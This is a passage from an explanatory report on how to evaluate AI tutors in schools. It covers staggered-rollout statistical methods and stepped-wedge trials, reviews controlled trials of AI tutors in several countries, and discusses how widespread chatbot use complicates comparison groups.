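This matters less in practice when many schools never get the treatment, because they provide a clean comparison throughout. The documentation for a statistical package on CRAN, the main archive of software for the R language, applies Goodman-Bacon's breakdown to a reform of school mathematics in American states and its effect on later earnings. Comparisons with states that never adopted the reform made up 88 percent of the weight, while the troublesome comparisons of late with early adopters made up only about 5 percent. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) examines the abolition of primary school fees, which countries carried out in different years, and finds that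 about 26 percent of the country-years after abolition had a negative weight. In a dataset on American newspapers that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-examined, 40 percent of the weights were negative. A government that plans to reach every public school within a few years can expect a problem closer to the last two cases than to the mathematics reform.

### Repairing the estimate

The main repairs all avoid comparing a school that is just getting the tutor with one that already has it.

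Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate each group-time effect separately, comparing the schools that started in a given year with schools that never start or haven't started yet. The researcher then chooses how to combine these estimates. For questions about dependence, the natural choice is to average all schools in their first year of use, then all schools in their second, and so on, which shows how the effect develops. In the example, the method gives -2 for the first year of use but no direct estimate for the second, because by then no untreated schools remain for comparison.

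When every school eventually joins, Sun and Abraham's *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018) uses the last group to start as the comparison. Suppose that schools start in 2026, 2028 and 2030, and we want to estimate the effect on the 2026 schools. Callaway and Sant'Anna's second version would compare them with both later groups in 2027, but only with the 2030 group in 2029. Sun and Abraham would use the 2030 group in both years, so a change in the estimate between 2027 and 2029 can't come from a change in the comparison group. But their approach uses fewer schools, and if officials chose the order, the last schools to start may be the remote or reluctant ones that resemble the first schools least.

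De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille proposed an estimator that measures the effect at the moment schools switch. Their later survey, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), notes that in a staggered rollout it is identical to Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimate of the immediate effect. It works well for estimating effects in the first year but is not much use for the fifth.

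Roth and Sant'Anna's adjustment for chance differences between early and late schools is a related method. It can be far more precise than the others, but it requires a start date that is random or as good as random. All of these methods correct how the regression calculates the effect, but they don't make the parallel trends assumption any more plausible, so none of them can fix a rollout in which the early schools were already improving faster than the later ones.

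A cruder fix is to discard some data. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* suggests dropping the last years of the dataset, or keeping only a fixed number of years after each adoption, until no treated observation has a negative weight. This would suit a study of long-term effects poorly, because the discarded years are those with the longest exposure to the tutor.

Researchers have already used the newer methods on an AI product. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times. It uses Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator alongside the standard regression and another alternative, and it found faster development in the short term and more complex code in the long term. Because the early and later effects seem to differ, a single average would summarize both badly. The projects chose when to adopt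 Cursor, so the result still depends on parallel trends.

### Stepped-wedge trials

Medical researchers separately developed the same design and made the same mistake. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster (a hospital, ward or village) starts without the treatment, and clusters then receive it in random order until all have it. The name comes from the staircase that the treated clusters form in a diagram of the trial. A phase-in of AI tutors that reached every school in random order would be a stepped-wedge trial, with schools as the clusters.

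*The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (2015), a *BMJ* guide, gives the example of 17 Dutch nursing homes. A lottery assigned them to five start dates for a programme to diagnose and manage depression, and the researchers estimated that it cut the prevalence of depression by about 7 percentage points. They had to adjust for calendar time, because in a stepped wedge most treated observations come late and most untreated observations come early. If depression had already been falling, a simple comparison of treated and untreated months would have made the programme look more effective than it was. The guide also describes trials with a transition period, during which a cluster counts as neither treated nor untreated. That would suit schools, which may spend the first term setting up accounts.

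*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes "vertical" comparisons, between clusters in the same period, from "horizontal" ones, within a cluster before and after it crosses over. The lottery protects only the vertical comparisons. The horizontal ones mix the effect of the treatment with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

The *BMJ* guide's earliest example, from the Gambia in the 1980s, is also the most encouraging precedent for questions that take decades to answer. Doctors knew that a vaccine prevented hepatitis B infection but had no trial evidence that it prevented the liver disease that follows many years later. The government was going to vaccinate every infant, so the researchers introduced the vaccine in a new area every 10 to 12 weeks, in an order chosen by lottery, until it covered the country after about four years.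 *Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B* (Peto, Mendy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the study assigned about 125,000 infants, just under half of them to the vaccine. Around twenty years later, 0.8 percent of the fully vaccinated people tested were infected, compared with 12.4 percent of the unvaccinated.

Two details complicate the precedent. First, Peto and colleagues could reliably link only 28 percent of the young adults they recruited to their infant vaccination records, and the comparison depends on that minority. To avoid the same problem, an education ministry would need to record which pupils had the tutor, and from when, in a form that can still be matched to them in 2045. Second, the trial was motivated by liver cancer, but its effect on that outcome was still unreported at the time of a later review, *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B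 Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. The researchers had expected to see a clear difference from 2017 onwards.

Researchers usually analysed stepped-wedge trials with models that assumed an immediate and constant effect, as Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025) recount in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*. That assumption is reasonable for some treatments, such as a surgical safety checklist, which should work from the day a hospital adopts it. In *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021), Kenny and colleagues contrast the checklist with a new exercise programme for depression, which may take weeks or months to have its full effect. Habits of relying on a tutor seem much closer to the exercise programme. Kenny and colleagues showed that in such cases the standard model can produce an estimate with the opposite sign to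 the true average effect.

A trial in Melbourne shows how large the error may be in real data. Two hospitals withdrew weekend services such as physiotherapy from 12 wards, one ward per hospital at a time. Halkiewicz and Alexeev reanalysed the trial. With a constant-effect model, they estimated that hospital stays were about 12 percent longer after the withdrawal. With a separate effect for each period since the withdrawal, the average was about 26 percent. The higher figure assumes that the effect depends on how long a ward has been without the services. If it depends on the calendar month instead, the lower figure would be nearer the truth, and the data can't settle which assumption is right.

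The same model can recover the missing -6 in the tutor example. In year three, group one scores 494 and group two, in its first year of use, scores 498. If the first year of use always lowers scores by 2 points, group two would have scored 500 without the tutor, and group one, which scored 4 points lower, must have lost 6. This relies on the first year of use having the same effect in year three as in year two, which may be false if the developer replaced the AI model behind the tutor in between. Without that assumption, the year-three scores show only that the second year of use is 4 points worse than the first.

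Estimating a separate effect for each year of use also makes the estimates less precise. Holding back a few clusters until the study ends recovers much of the lost precision. In the Melbourne case, Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculated that keeping the service in two of the 12 wards throughout would have cut the estimate's variance, a measure of its uncertainty, by 30 percent, and keeping it in four or five by about 40 percent.

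A test for whether the effect changes over time can miss a large change, so finding nothing is weak grounds for using the simpler model. Halkiewicz and Alexeev examined this problem in a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients at 18 health facilities, where they found no detectable change in the effect over time. The test had only a 37 percent chance of detecting even a change large enough to halve the reliability of the standard model's confidence interval, the range of plausible values around the estimate. An AI tutor's harms may take years to build up, so researchers would do better to plan for a changing effect before the first school starts.

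## What controlled trials of AI tutors have found

Supporters of short trials expect any serious harm from an AI tutor to appear within weeks, once pupils have to work without the tutor. In the experiment that best supports this view, the harm appeared within a 90-minute lesson.

### An answer on request

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, each had four mathematics sessions. In every session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. The exam problems closely matched the practice ones.

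The classes differed only in how they practised. About a third worked with their textbook and notes. Others used a general chatbot built on GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. The rest used a tutor built on the same model, but its hidden instructions directed it to give hints rather than answers and included teacher-supplied solutions and common pupil mistakes.

During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group, which had no AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, a difference of about 0.2 SD. The tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, with no measurable gain.

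Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mostly used the chatbot as a crutch. It may also have taught them wrong methods, since it was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers sent it the message pupils typed most often, "What is the answer?" But pupils' exam losses were not much bigger on the kinds of problem it usually got wrong. The researchers estimate by regression that a chatbot that never made a mistake would still have caused about two thirds of the loss, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss at all. GPT-4's age is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the result. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, but pupils could still rely on it to do the work for them.

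The 2025 journal version was retitled *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Guardrails here are restrictions that stop an AI from simply giving the answer, and the Turkish result is the best evidence that they matter. It doesn't show which restriction made the difference, because the tutor's hints and the teachers' solutions were introduced together. It also doesn't show that an open chatbot always does harm.

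Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and the students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher. About a week later, again without AI, they scored 0.21 SD higher on another test and wrote better essays.

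The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor, mainly to explain concepts, and faded for those who had it write for them. This closely fits the Turkish result, but the second group was probably small. About 70 percent of the students allowed AI used it, and Contractor and Reyes put 9 percent of those users in the group that had it do the work. If roughly 105 students were allowed AI, that makes about seven people. They also chose to use it that way, so they may have cared less about the topic from the start. The pattern is plausible, but such a small, self-selected group can't establish it.

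Incentives may help explain why a chatbot hurt pupils in Turkey and helped students at Middlebury. In the Turkish school, practice scores counted towards final grades, so pupils benefited immediately from copying an answer. The Middlebury students were told at the start that their main task was to learn the topic and that tests would follow. The type of task may also matter. Students can learn a good deal about carbon capture, the Middlebury topic, by reading a clear explanation. The Turkish pupils' mathematics exam required them to carry out a method themselves, and reading someone else's working is poor preparation for that. Neither experiment varied the incentives or the type of task, so both explanations are guesses.

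A tutoring product made for a course also reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades in a University of Maryland trial described by Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In the autumn of 2025, the trial randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. The provost had asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

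### Two years in Tennessee, eight weeks in Sierra Leone

The longest of these trials produced some of the smallest gains. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years, from 2024 to 2026. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, a lottery picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with practice exercises, where pupils could open the AI tutor Khanmigo with one click. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work.

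Pupils in the grades with Khanmigo gained an average of about 0.06 SD per school year over the two years, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The gain was about 0.08 SD in the second year, when pupils practised more, and the implied gain for those who attended the remedial sessions throughout that year was 0.14 SD. The outcome was the district's ordinary screening test, which pupils sat at the end of each term while Khanmigo was still part of their lessons. Oreopoulos and Low had also registered the state mathematics exam as an equally important outcome, but its results were not ready when they published. That exam would be a useful check, because Khan Academy uses screening test scores to choose each pupil's exercises, and some of the gain could come from practising what the screening test covers.

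Nearly all pupils tried the tutor, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In a paraphrased example, a pupil asks for the answer, gets another question back and replies that there is no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong. Oreopoulos and Low attribute most of the gain to the practice exercises. The gain per hour of practice was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI, and pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better once the researchers accounted for how many skills they had mastered.

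Trials in Africa have found much larger gains in much less time. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Over six weeks, pupils of about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot then running on GPT-4, and teachers supplied opening prompts that told it to act as a tutor. On a pencil-and-paper test at the end, pupils who had won a place by lottery scored 0.31 SD higher than those who had not, and 0.24 SD higher on the English questions alone. (The test also had questions about digital skills and AI, which pupils in the programme had naturally learned something about.)

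The Nigerian result has some weak points. Only 64 percent of the pupils who won a place took the final test, and only 50 percent of the pupils who did not win a place took it. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils, and it stayed positive. But when they left out the largest school, which made up a third of the sample, the overall gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

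The Sierra Leonean trial, mentioned earlier, tested Google's Guided Learning for eight weeks. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, a lottery assigned half of the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons, while the others had ordinary lessons. Pupils shared tablets or computers in pairs, and the teacher introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards. The classes with Guided Learning gained 0.26 SD, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside company to write, run and score the tests. It also told teachers to allow Gemini only in the designated lessons, a rule that would bar it from the test.

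| Place | Learners | Time with the AI programme | Comparison group | Difference on the test | When they took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, open chatbot | Grades 9–11 | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Textbook and notes | −0.2 SD | Same session |
| Turkey, guarded tutor | Grades 9–11 | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Textbook and notes | About 0 | Same session |
| Middlebury, any AI | Undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | Same task without AI | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD | Same session, then a week later |
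| Tennessee, Khanmigo | Grades 6–8, behind in mathematics | About 6 hours in year one, 11 in year two | Usual remedial work, often with software | +0.06 SD a year | End of each term, programme still running |
| Nigeria, Copilot | Aged about 15 | Up to 18 hours over six weeks | No extra lessons | +0.24 SD in English | End of the programme |
| Sierra Leone, Guided Learning | Grades 7–8 | About 15 hours over eight weeks | Ordinary mathematics lessons | +0.26 SD | Within days |

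### Does more use explain bigger gains?

Tennessee's pupils had the AI programme for far longer than any others in the table, but they spent few hours on it. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades averaged about 11 hours of practice in the second year, including those who had left the remedial sessions because they had caught up. Pupils in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours in eight weeks. The two-year trial therefore provides very little evidence about the effects of two years of heavy use.

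Pupils in Tennessee also gained less from each hour, so the number of hours doesn't explain the whole difference. The researchers' estimates work out at about 0.007 SD per hour in Tennessee, 0.016 in Sierra Leone and 0.02 in Nigeria. These figures assume every hour is worth the same. This is doubtful because De Simone and colleagues mention signs that pupils in Nigeria learned almost nothing in the first few days, while they got used to the chatbot.

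The kind of use also differed. In Sierra Leone, pupils spent class time working with the AI while a teacher in the room kept the lesson going. In Tennessee, a pupil who was stuck had to decide to ask for help. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open automatically soon after the page loaded, but the share of sessions in which pupils wrote to it hardly changed. The earlier British trial of LearnLM avoided this problem because a wrong answer opened the chat, so every pupil assigned to tutoring who got stuck entered a conversation.

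A trial may soon test much heavier use. Chen (2026), in *Learning with Machines*, registered a trial in eight rural Chinese middle schools in which ninth-graders attend a daily two-hour session with the chatbot Doubao. Six sessions would add up to more time than the average Tennessee pupil spent practising in a year. A trial this intensive would be much more likely to reveal dependence, provided it followed the pupils for long enough.

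### What the other pupils were doing

Differences in comparison groups explain more of the disagreement between trials than differences in hours do. Nigerian pupils without a place in the programme had no extra lessons, so the gain of 0.24 SD is the combined effect of up to 18 more hours of English, a teacher in the room and a chatbot. Some of that gain would presumably have come from the same hours with a good workbook.

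In Tennessee, the comparison pupils spent the same time on remedial mathematics, and 14 of the 18 schools used practice software without conversational AI for at least some of that time, so the trial measures how much Khan Academy with Khanmigo improves on help that was already fairly good. In Sierra Leone, both groups had the same number of mathematics lessons and all the teachers had attended the same training, so the comparison is fairer than the one in Nigeria. But only one group had devices and a new lesson structure built around pair work, so the trial can't separate the effects of those changes from Gemini's.

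In the British trial, the size of the AI's advantage depended on the comparison group. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that, on the first question of the next topic, pupils helped by the supervised AI did 5.5 percentage points better than pupils helped by a human tutor alone and 10 points better than pupils given only a pre-written hint.

Older software has also produced large gains where the alternative was weak. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India whose software adjusted exercises to each pupil's level without a language model. It raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months. The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean gains are about that size, so it is quite possible that structured practice accounts for most of them and conversation with the AI adds little.

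The largest trial on this subject tested software of that older kind. In *Putting AI to the Test*, Ma, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 8,647 pupils in 315 rural Chinese primary school classes to one of three groups to test AI-driven software that personalises instruction. The software is closer to Khan Academy's exercises than to Khanmigo, so despite its size, the trial isn't evidence about chatting with a tutor. To find out what the conversation adds, researchers would need to give one group the practice software and another the same software with a chat tutor added. None of the trials in the table did this.

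### Age, subject and starting point

The results don't vary consistently with age. Undergraduates gained from AI at Middlebury but did worse with it at Maryland. Teenagers did worse with an open chatbot in Turkey but gained from a guided one in Sierra Leone. Within the Sierra Leonean trial, grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils lost about 0.08 SD. One year of age seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide, and chance could account for some of it because grade 7 had only 16 classes.

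Pupils' prior knowledge looks like a more promising explanation. In both African trials, pupils who started with higher scores gained more. In Sierra Leone, each additional SD in starting score went with a further gain of about 0.2 SD. If that relationship is linear, the benefit vanishes for pupils about 1.3 SD below the average. This explanation would also fit the Tennessee trial, where all the pupils were behind, but Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference between stronger and weaker pupils there. Bastani and colleagues also found little sign that effects varied by type of pupil in Turkey. Contractor and Reyes mention a similar split among adults in a study by Autor and colleagues, where an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

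If this pattern holds up, it is bad news for national programmes meant to help children who are behind. It also means that a trial's average result can be positive while the weakest pupils, who are most obviously at risk of never acquiring a skill, gain nothing or lose ground.

The trials provide the least evidence on how effects differ by subject. Most of them tested mathematics, the Nigerian one tested English, and the Maryland courses included English, mathematics, biology and social science. Researchers haven't run the same tutor in the same schools across several subjects. The closest comparison is OpenAI's study mode experiment, described earlier, which found a gain in microeconomics and no clear effect in neuroscience.

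Guardrails explain the difference between the two Turkish tools well, but they probably explain little else. Nigeria and Sierra Leone saw bigger gains than Tennessee, and the best explanation seems to be the quality of what the comparison groups were doing, although nobody has tested that directly.

### Where the trials stop

Most of the trials tested students almost immediately. Turkish pupils sat the exam minutes after the practice. In Sierra Leone, researchers had finished collecting data by 10 December 2025, five days after the last week of lessons with Gemini, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. The Middlebury students came back for their test after a week.

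The longest follow-up in any of these trials was a by-product of the Tennessee lottery, which had fixed which grades got Khanmigo. After the first year, some pupils moved up from a grade that had it to one that didn't, and they took the same tests about a year after they had stopped using it. They scored 0.058 SD higher than pupils who had never had it, but the plausible range runs from about −0.07 to +0.18, so the data fit both a small lasting loss and a gain twice as large as the programme's effect in its better year. Oreopoulos and Low call the result uninformative. Earlier tests, in the autumn after the first year, showed a difference of almost exactly zero, but the first-year effect had been so small (0.02 SD) that there was little to fade.

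Even a precise result would have been of limited use here, because few of these pupils could have become dependent on Khanmigo. On average, they practised on Khan Academy for about six hours in that first year and wrote to Khanmigo in only a small part of that time. So the longest follow-up came after light use, and the researchers whose pupils used AI tutors more intensively stopped testing within days.

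None of the trials in the table tested general reasoning with problems from outside the subject pupils had been studying. Several tested a little more than the lessons covered. In Nigeria, the schools' own end-of-year English exam covered the whole year's work, and pupils in the programme scored 0.21 SD higher on it. In Sierra Leone, half the test questions came from outside the period of the trial, including material from earlier grades. Google had planned to report separate effects for areas such as algebra and geometry but dropped this because there were too few questions on each. The most interesting attempt is the second essay in Contractor and Reyes's trial. Graders gave the students who had been allowed AI higher marks for using evidence and examples, which is at least part of reasoning well. But the essay was on the topic they had studied the week before, so it can't show whether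 they would argue better about something new.

The Turkish experiment also gives a hint about epistemic effects, because pupils in both AI groups misjudged what they had learned. Those who had used the open chatbot did worse on the exam without realising it, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better. Pupils who can't tell that a tool isn't helping them are unlikely to stop using it on their own. At Middlebury, students who had used AI guessed its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while non-users overestimated it.

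### Adding up short gains

De Simone and colleagues extrapolated the Nigerian result to a full school year, stating their assumptions. Each session a pupil attended was worth about 0.03 SD, and a school year has room for 72 sessions, so perfect attendance for a year would yield about 2.2 SD. That would lift an average pupil above nearly 99 percent of those without the programme. With half the sessions attended, they get 1.2 SD.

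The lower of those figures is about fifteen times the gain in the better year in Tennessee. The two programmes differ in too many ways for this comparison to refute the projection, but it does show how heavily the projection depends on the assumption of constant returns. The evidence for that assumption comes from twelve sessions. Pupils might learn the most from the sessions that fix their most common mistakes and less from later ones. The enthusiasm that sent children in Sierra Leone running to class could also wear off.

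In Tennessee, among pupils observed in both years, those who first got the programme in year two gained 0.22 SD that year, while those in their second year gained 0.09 SD. Oreopoulos and Low treat the comparison as exploratory because it covers about 1,000 pupils who were still eligible for remedial sessions, and eligibility depends on scores. The pupils who benefited most in year one may have caught up and left, but diminishing returns would produce the same figures. In either case, doubling the first year's gain would have given the wrong figure for two years.

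Supporters of repeated short trials propose running a new one every term, but each would estimate only the effect of a pupil's first few weeks with an AI tutor. By combining the trials, researchers might estimate the effect of the first month very precisely, but they would learn nothing about the effect of the thirtieth month.

Short-term gains can also coexist with a loss in reasoning that builds up over time. A pupil who never worked out why denominators have to match might still do a little better on every end-of-topic test, because the questions resemble the ones she practised. Every short trial would accurately record that benefit but would not detect the loss.

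Short trials have still produced useful evidence. Bastani and colleagues found a large harm within a single lesson and showed that the same model with different instructions avoided it, which a ministry needs to know when choosing between products. In Tennessee, researchers could explain a disappointing result from records of pupils' messages, which they could not have done from test scores alone. The Maryland trial gave the university evidence of harm before the assistant reached all its students.

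A short trial that finds no harm gives little reassurance about long-term effects. The Turkish tutor with guardrails is the best available example, and its plausible effect after four sessions ranges from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD. A loss of about 0.11 SD would be serious if it recurred every year. Nothing in the trial suggests that this is happening, but the trial was too small and too short to rule it out.

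## Whether schools without the tutor are still a comparison

A national programme can show what years of AI tutoring do to pupils only if the schools still waiting for a tutor show how children develop without one. When Estonia's Tiger Leap programme put computers into every school in the 1990s, pupils in schools that were still waiting presumably did most of their work without them. But the e-Governance Academy points out that pupils already had access to AI before the national AI programme began. How much this weakens the comparison depends on how much pupils in waiting schools use AI and what they use it for.

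### How many pupils already use chatbots

Estimates of how many students already use AI depend heavily on what a survey asks. According to Euronews (2026), the website of AI Leap, Estonia's national programme, puts use before the programme at 64 to 90 percent of students. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning*, by Granström and Oppi, reports a 2024 survey of 15,631 Estonian pupils. In grades 10 to 12, 90 percent said they used AI tools for learning, which matches the top of AI Leap's range, and in grades 6 to 9, 74 percent did. The paper also cites an Estonian survey that asked only about the past month, in which 66 percent of pupils in grades 3 to 9 had used generative AI. These numbers are rough because pupils reported their own use and the schools in Granström and Oppi's survey had volunteered.

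A pupil who once asked ChatGPT for an essay title could truthfully say yes when asked whether they had ever used a chatbot. PISA 2025 asked 15-year-olds how often they used chatbots. Estonian pupils sat it before the national app opened to them in late January 2026, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The OECD (2026) country note for Estonia reports that 58 percent used chatbots at least once a week to help them learn, compared with 46 percent across OECD countries. Only 7 percent never or almost never used them for any of the schoolwork tasks in the questionnaire, compared with an OECD average of 14 percent. That share was almost 40 percent in Japan and 4 percent in Vietnam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

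Daily use is much rarer, at no more than about a fifth of pupils across the OECD. So a waiting school, where most pupils ask a chatbot something each week, can still differ meaningfully from a school where pupils work with a tutor in every mathematics lesson. But pupils in both schools use AI, so the comparison is between different amounts and kinds of use.

The kind of AI pupils use matters because many use chatbots for what a tutor is supposed to prevent. The most common uses in Granström and Oppi's survey were answering homework questions and coming up with ideas. In the other Estonian survey, about a quarter of the pupils who used AI said they used it to complete tasks for them. New York City has banned AI tools for elementary and middle school students this school year, The Star reports, but school rules can't do much about what pupils use for homework at home.

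### Lower scores among chatbot users

If chatbots harm pupils' reasoning, the harm is already present in the waiting schools, and PISA 2025 seems to indicate how large it is. In most countries, pupils who did not use chatbots for specific tasks such as summarising a text, researching a new topic or drafting an assignment scored higher in science than pupils who did, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. The average gap is around 20 points, or about a year of schooling, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. For drafting, pupils who never use AI scored 28 points higher than those who use it almost every day (509 against 481). Pupils who used chatbots weekly for the vaguer purpose "to help me learn" scored about the same as non-users.

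None of this measures the effect of chatbots, because pupils chose whether to use them. A pupil who can't write up an experiment has more reason to ask ChatGPT to draft it than one who can, and would have scored lower even without ChatGPT. PISA tests each pupil only once, so there is no earlier score to show who was already behind.

The OECD adjusted the scores for family background, but this probably increased the lead of pupils who never use AI for schoolwork, because they come from poorer homes on average. Differences in ability and habits probably matter more. For the specific tasks, for example, non-users report asking other people for help more often than infrequent users do.

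The scores of pupils who hardly ever use chatbots are a clearer sign of selection. For summarising and research, pupils who used a chatbot only once or twice a year did worse than both pupils who never used one and pupils who used one between once a month and twice a week. Two conversations a year can't lower a pupil's science score by much, so at least that part of the gap must come from differences between the pupils themselves. The same differences may explain some or all of the gap for daily users.

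The OECD cautions that the pattern doesn't necessarily mean AI lowers performance and may reflect who adopts it and how. The 28 points could be mostly harm from AI or mostly selection, so a ministry can't use the figure to correct its own results.

### The official tutor against everything else

Economists dealt with the same problem in research on Head Start, an American federal programme that provides free preschool for children from poor families. In 2002, a lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants were offered a place. In the first year, the offer raised test scores by 0.19 SD among three-year-olds and 0.14 SD among four-year-olds. By the third year, the overall gain had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD, and many people concluded that Head Start didn't work.

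Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found that about 32 percent of the children without a Head Start offer attended another preschool, usually a publicly funded one, compared with 8 percent of the children with an offer. The offer also cut the share of children at home from 55 to under 10 percent. So about a third of the children whom the offer brought into Head Start would have gone to preschool anyway. Kline and Walters estimate that Head Start had large effects on the children who would otherwise have stayed at home and small effects on those who would have attended another preschool. The lottery result was an average of these two effects.

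The same averaging can make a harmful AI tutor look helpful. Suppose a ministry offers a tutor to half its schools by lottery. Because of the offer, 10 percent of pupils in those schools use the tutor instead of no AI, and 30 percent use it instead of a general chatbot. The offer changes nothing for the other 60 percent. Compared with using no AI, the tutor lowers a pupil's score on an unassisted test by 0.10 SD and the chatbot by 0.20 SD.

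| Pupils | Share | Score without the offer, relative to no AI | Score with the offer, relative to no AI | Change | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from no AI to the tutor | 10% | 0 | −0.10 SD | −0.10 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Switch from a chatbot to the tutor | 30% | −0.20 SD | −0.10 SD | +0.10 SD | +0.03 SD |
| Do the same either way | 60% | Same with and without | Same with and without | 0 | 0 |
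| All pupils | 100% | | | | **+0.02 SD** |

The rollout shows a gain of 0.02 SD, although every pupil who uses the tutor scores lower than they would have without any AI. The lottery was fair, the calculation is correct, and the tutor is an improvement on what pupils in this country were doing. But a parent who reads that AI tutors raise scores will probably conclude that a child who uses no AI would benefit from one, when that child would actually lose 0.10 SD. If chatbots had never existed and the same 40 percent of pupils had taken up the tutor, the rollout would have shown a loss of 0.04 SD.

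The result also depends on how common chatbots are. If 30 percent of pupils had switched to the tutor from no AI and 10 percent from a chatbot, the estimated effect of the same tutor would have been a loss of 0.02 SD. So a tutor could look harmful in Japan and helpful in Vietnam even if its effect on each kind of pupil were the same in both countries.

Kline and Walters don't see substitution as a flaw in the Head Start experiment. A government deciding whether to offer more places needs to know how the programme compares with whatever the children would otherwise do, and a lottery measures that. By the same reasoning, +0.02 SD is the right figure for a minister deciding whether to extend the official tutor to more schools, but not for deciding whether eleven-year-olds should do their homework without AI or for judging whether AI tutoring makes children dependent.

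### Separating the two effects

In principle, researchers can estimate both effects if the mix of places the offer draws pupils from varies across the country. Kline and Walters used a more elaborate version of this idea, relying on differences in how various kinds of families responded to a Head Start offer.

Suppose the table describes the cities, and in rural areas the shares are the other way round. The two results give two equations:

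cities: 0.10 × (effect on pupils from no AI) + 0.30 × (effect on pupils from a chatbot) = +0.02

rural areas: 0.30 × (effect on pupils from no AI) + 0.10 × (effect on pupils from a chatbot) = −0.02

The only pair of effects that satisfies both is −0.10 SD for pupils who would have used no AI and +0.10 SD for pupils who would have used a chatbot. The ministry now knows that the tutor is worse than no AI and better than a chatbot, even though no school in the country is free of AI.

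This works only if the tutor affects similar pupils in the same way in both places. Rural areas with few chatbot users may also have slower internet and less experienced teachers, and either could change how well a tutor works. If either did, the equations would still have a solution, but it would be wrong.

The ministry also needs to know what pupils in the waiting schools are using, and asking them may not be enough. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who clearly used AI in a problematic way denied doing so. If many pupils use chatbots but say they use no AI, the shares in the equations are wrong too.

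Another difficulty is that a pupil can use the official tutor in class and ChatGPT in the evening, whereas a child attends only one preschool. Kline and Walters could reasonably assume that an offer from Head Start never sends a child from home care to a different preschool. But a teacher who introduces the official tutor could easily make a cautious pupil comfortable enough to try a general chatbot as well. Any harm from the chatbot would then be part of the effect of the offer, but the equations would attribute it to the tutor itself.

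### When pupils hardly use the tutor

In the example, 40 percent of pupils use the tutor because the school offered it, which may be optimistic. Estonia's app had 7,700 activated accounts among roughly 20,000 eligible pupils by March 2026, and activating an account takes far less effort than using the app every week.

In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised trials of an AI reading platform with younger American children. Pupils were meant to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week, and the company behind the platform says that benefits typically begin after 30 minutes of use a week. Among pupils who worked on their own, 61 percent in one district and 53 percent in the other ever used the platform. Most weeks, pupils didn't open it at all, and average use, including those who never used it, was about 2 minutes a week in one district and 5 in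 the other.

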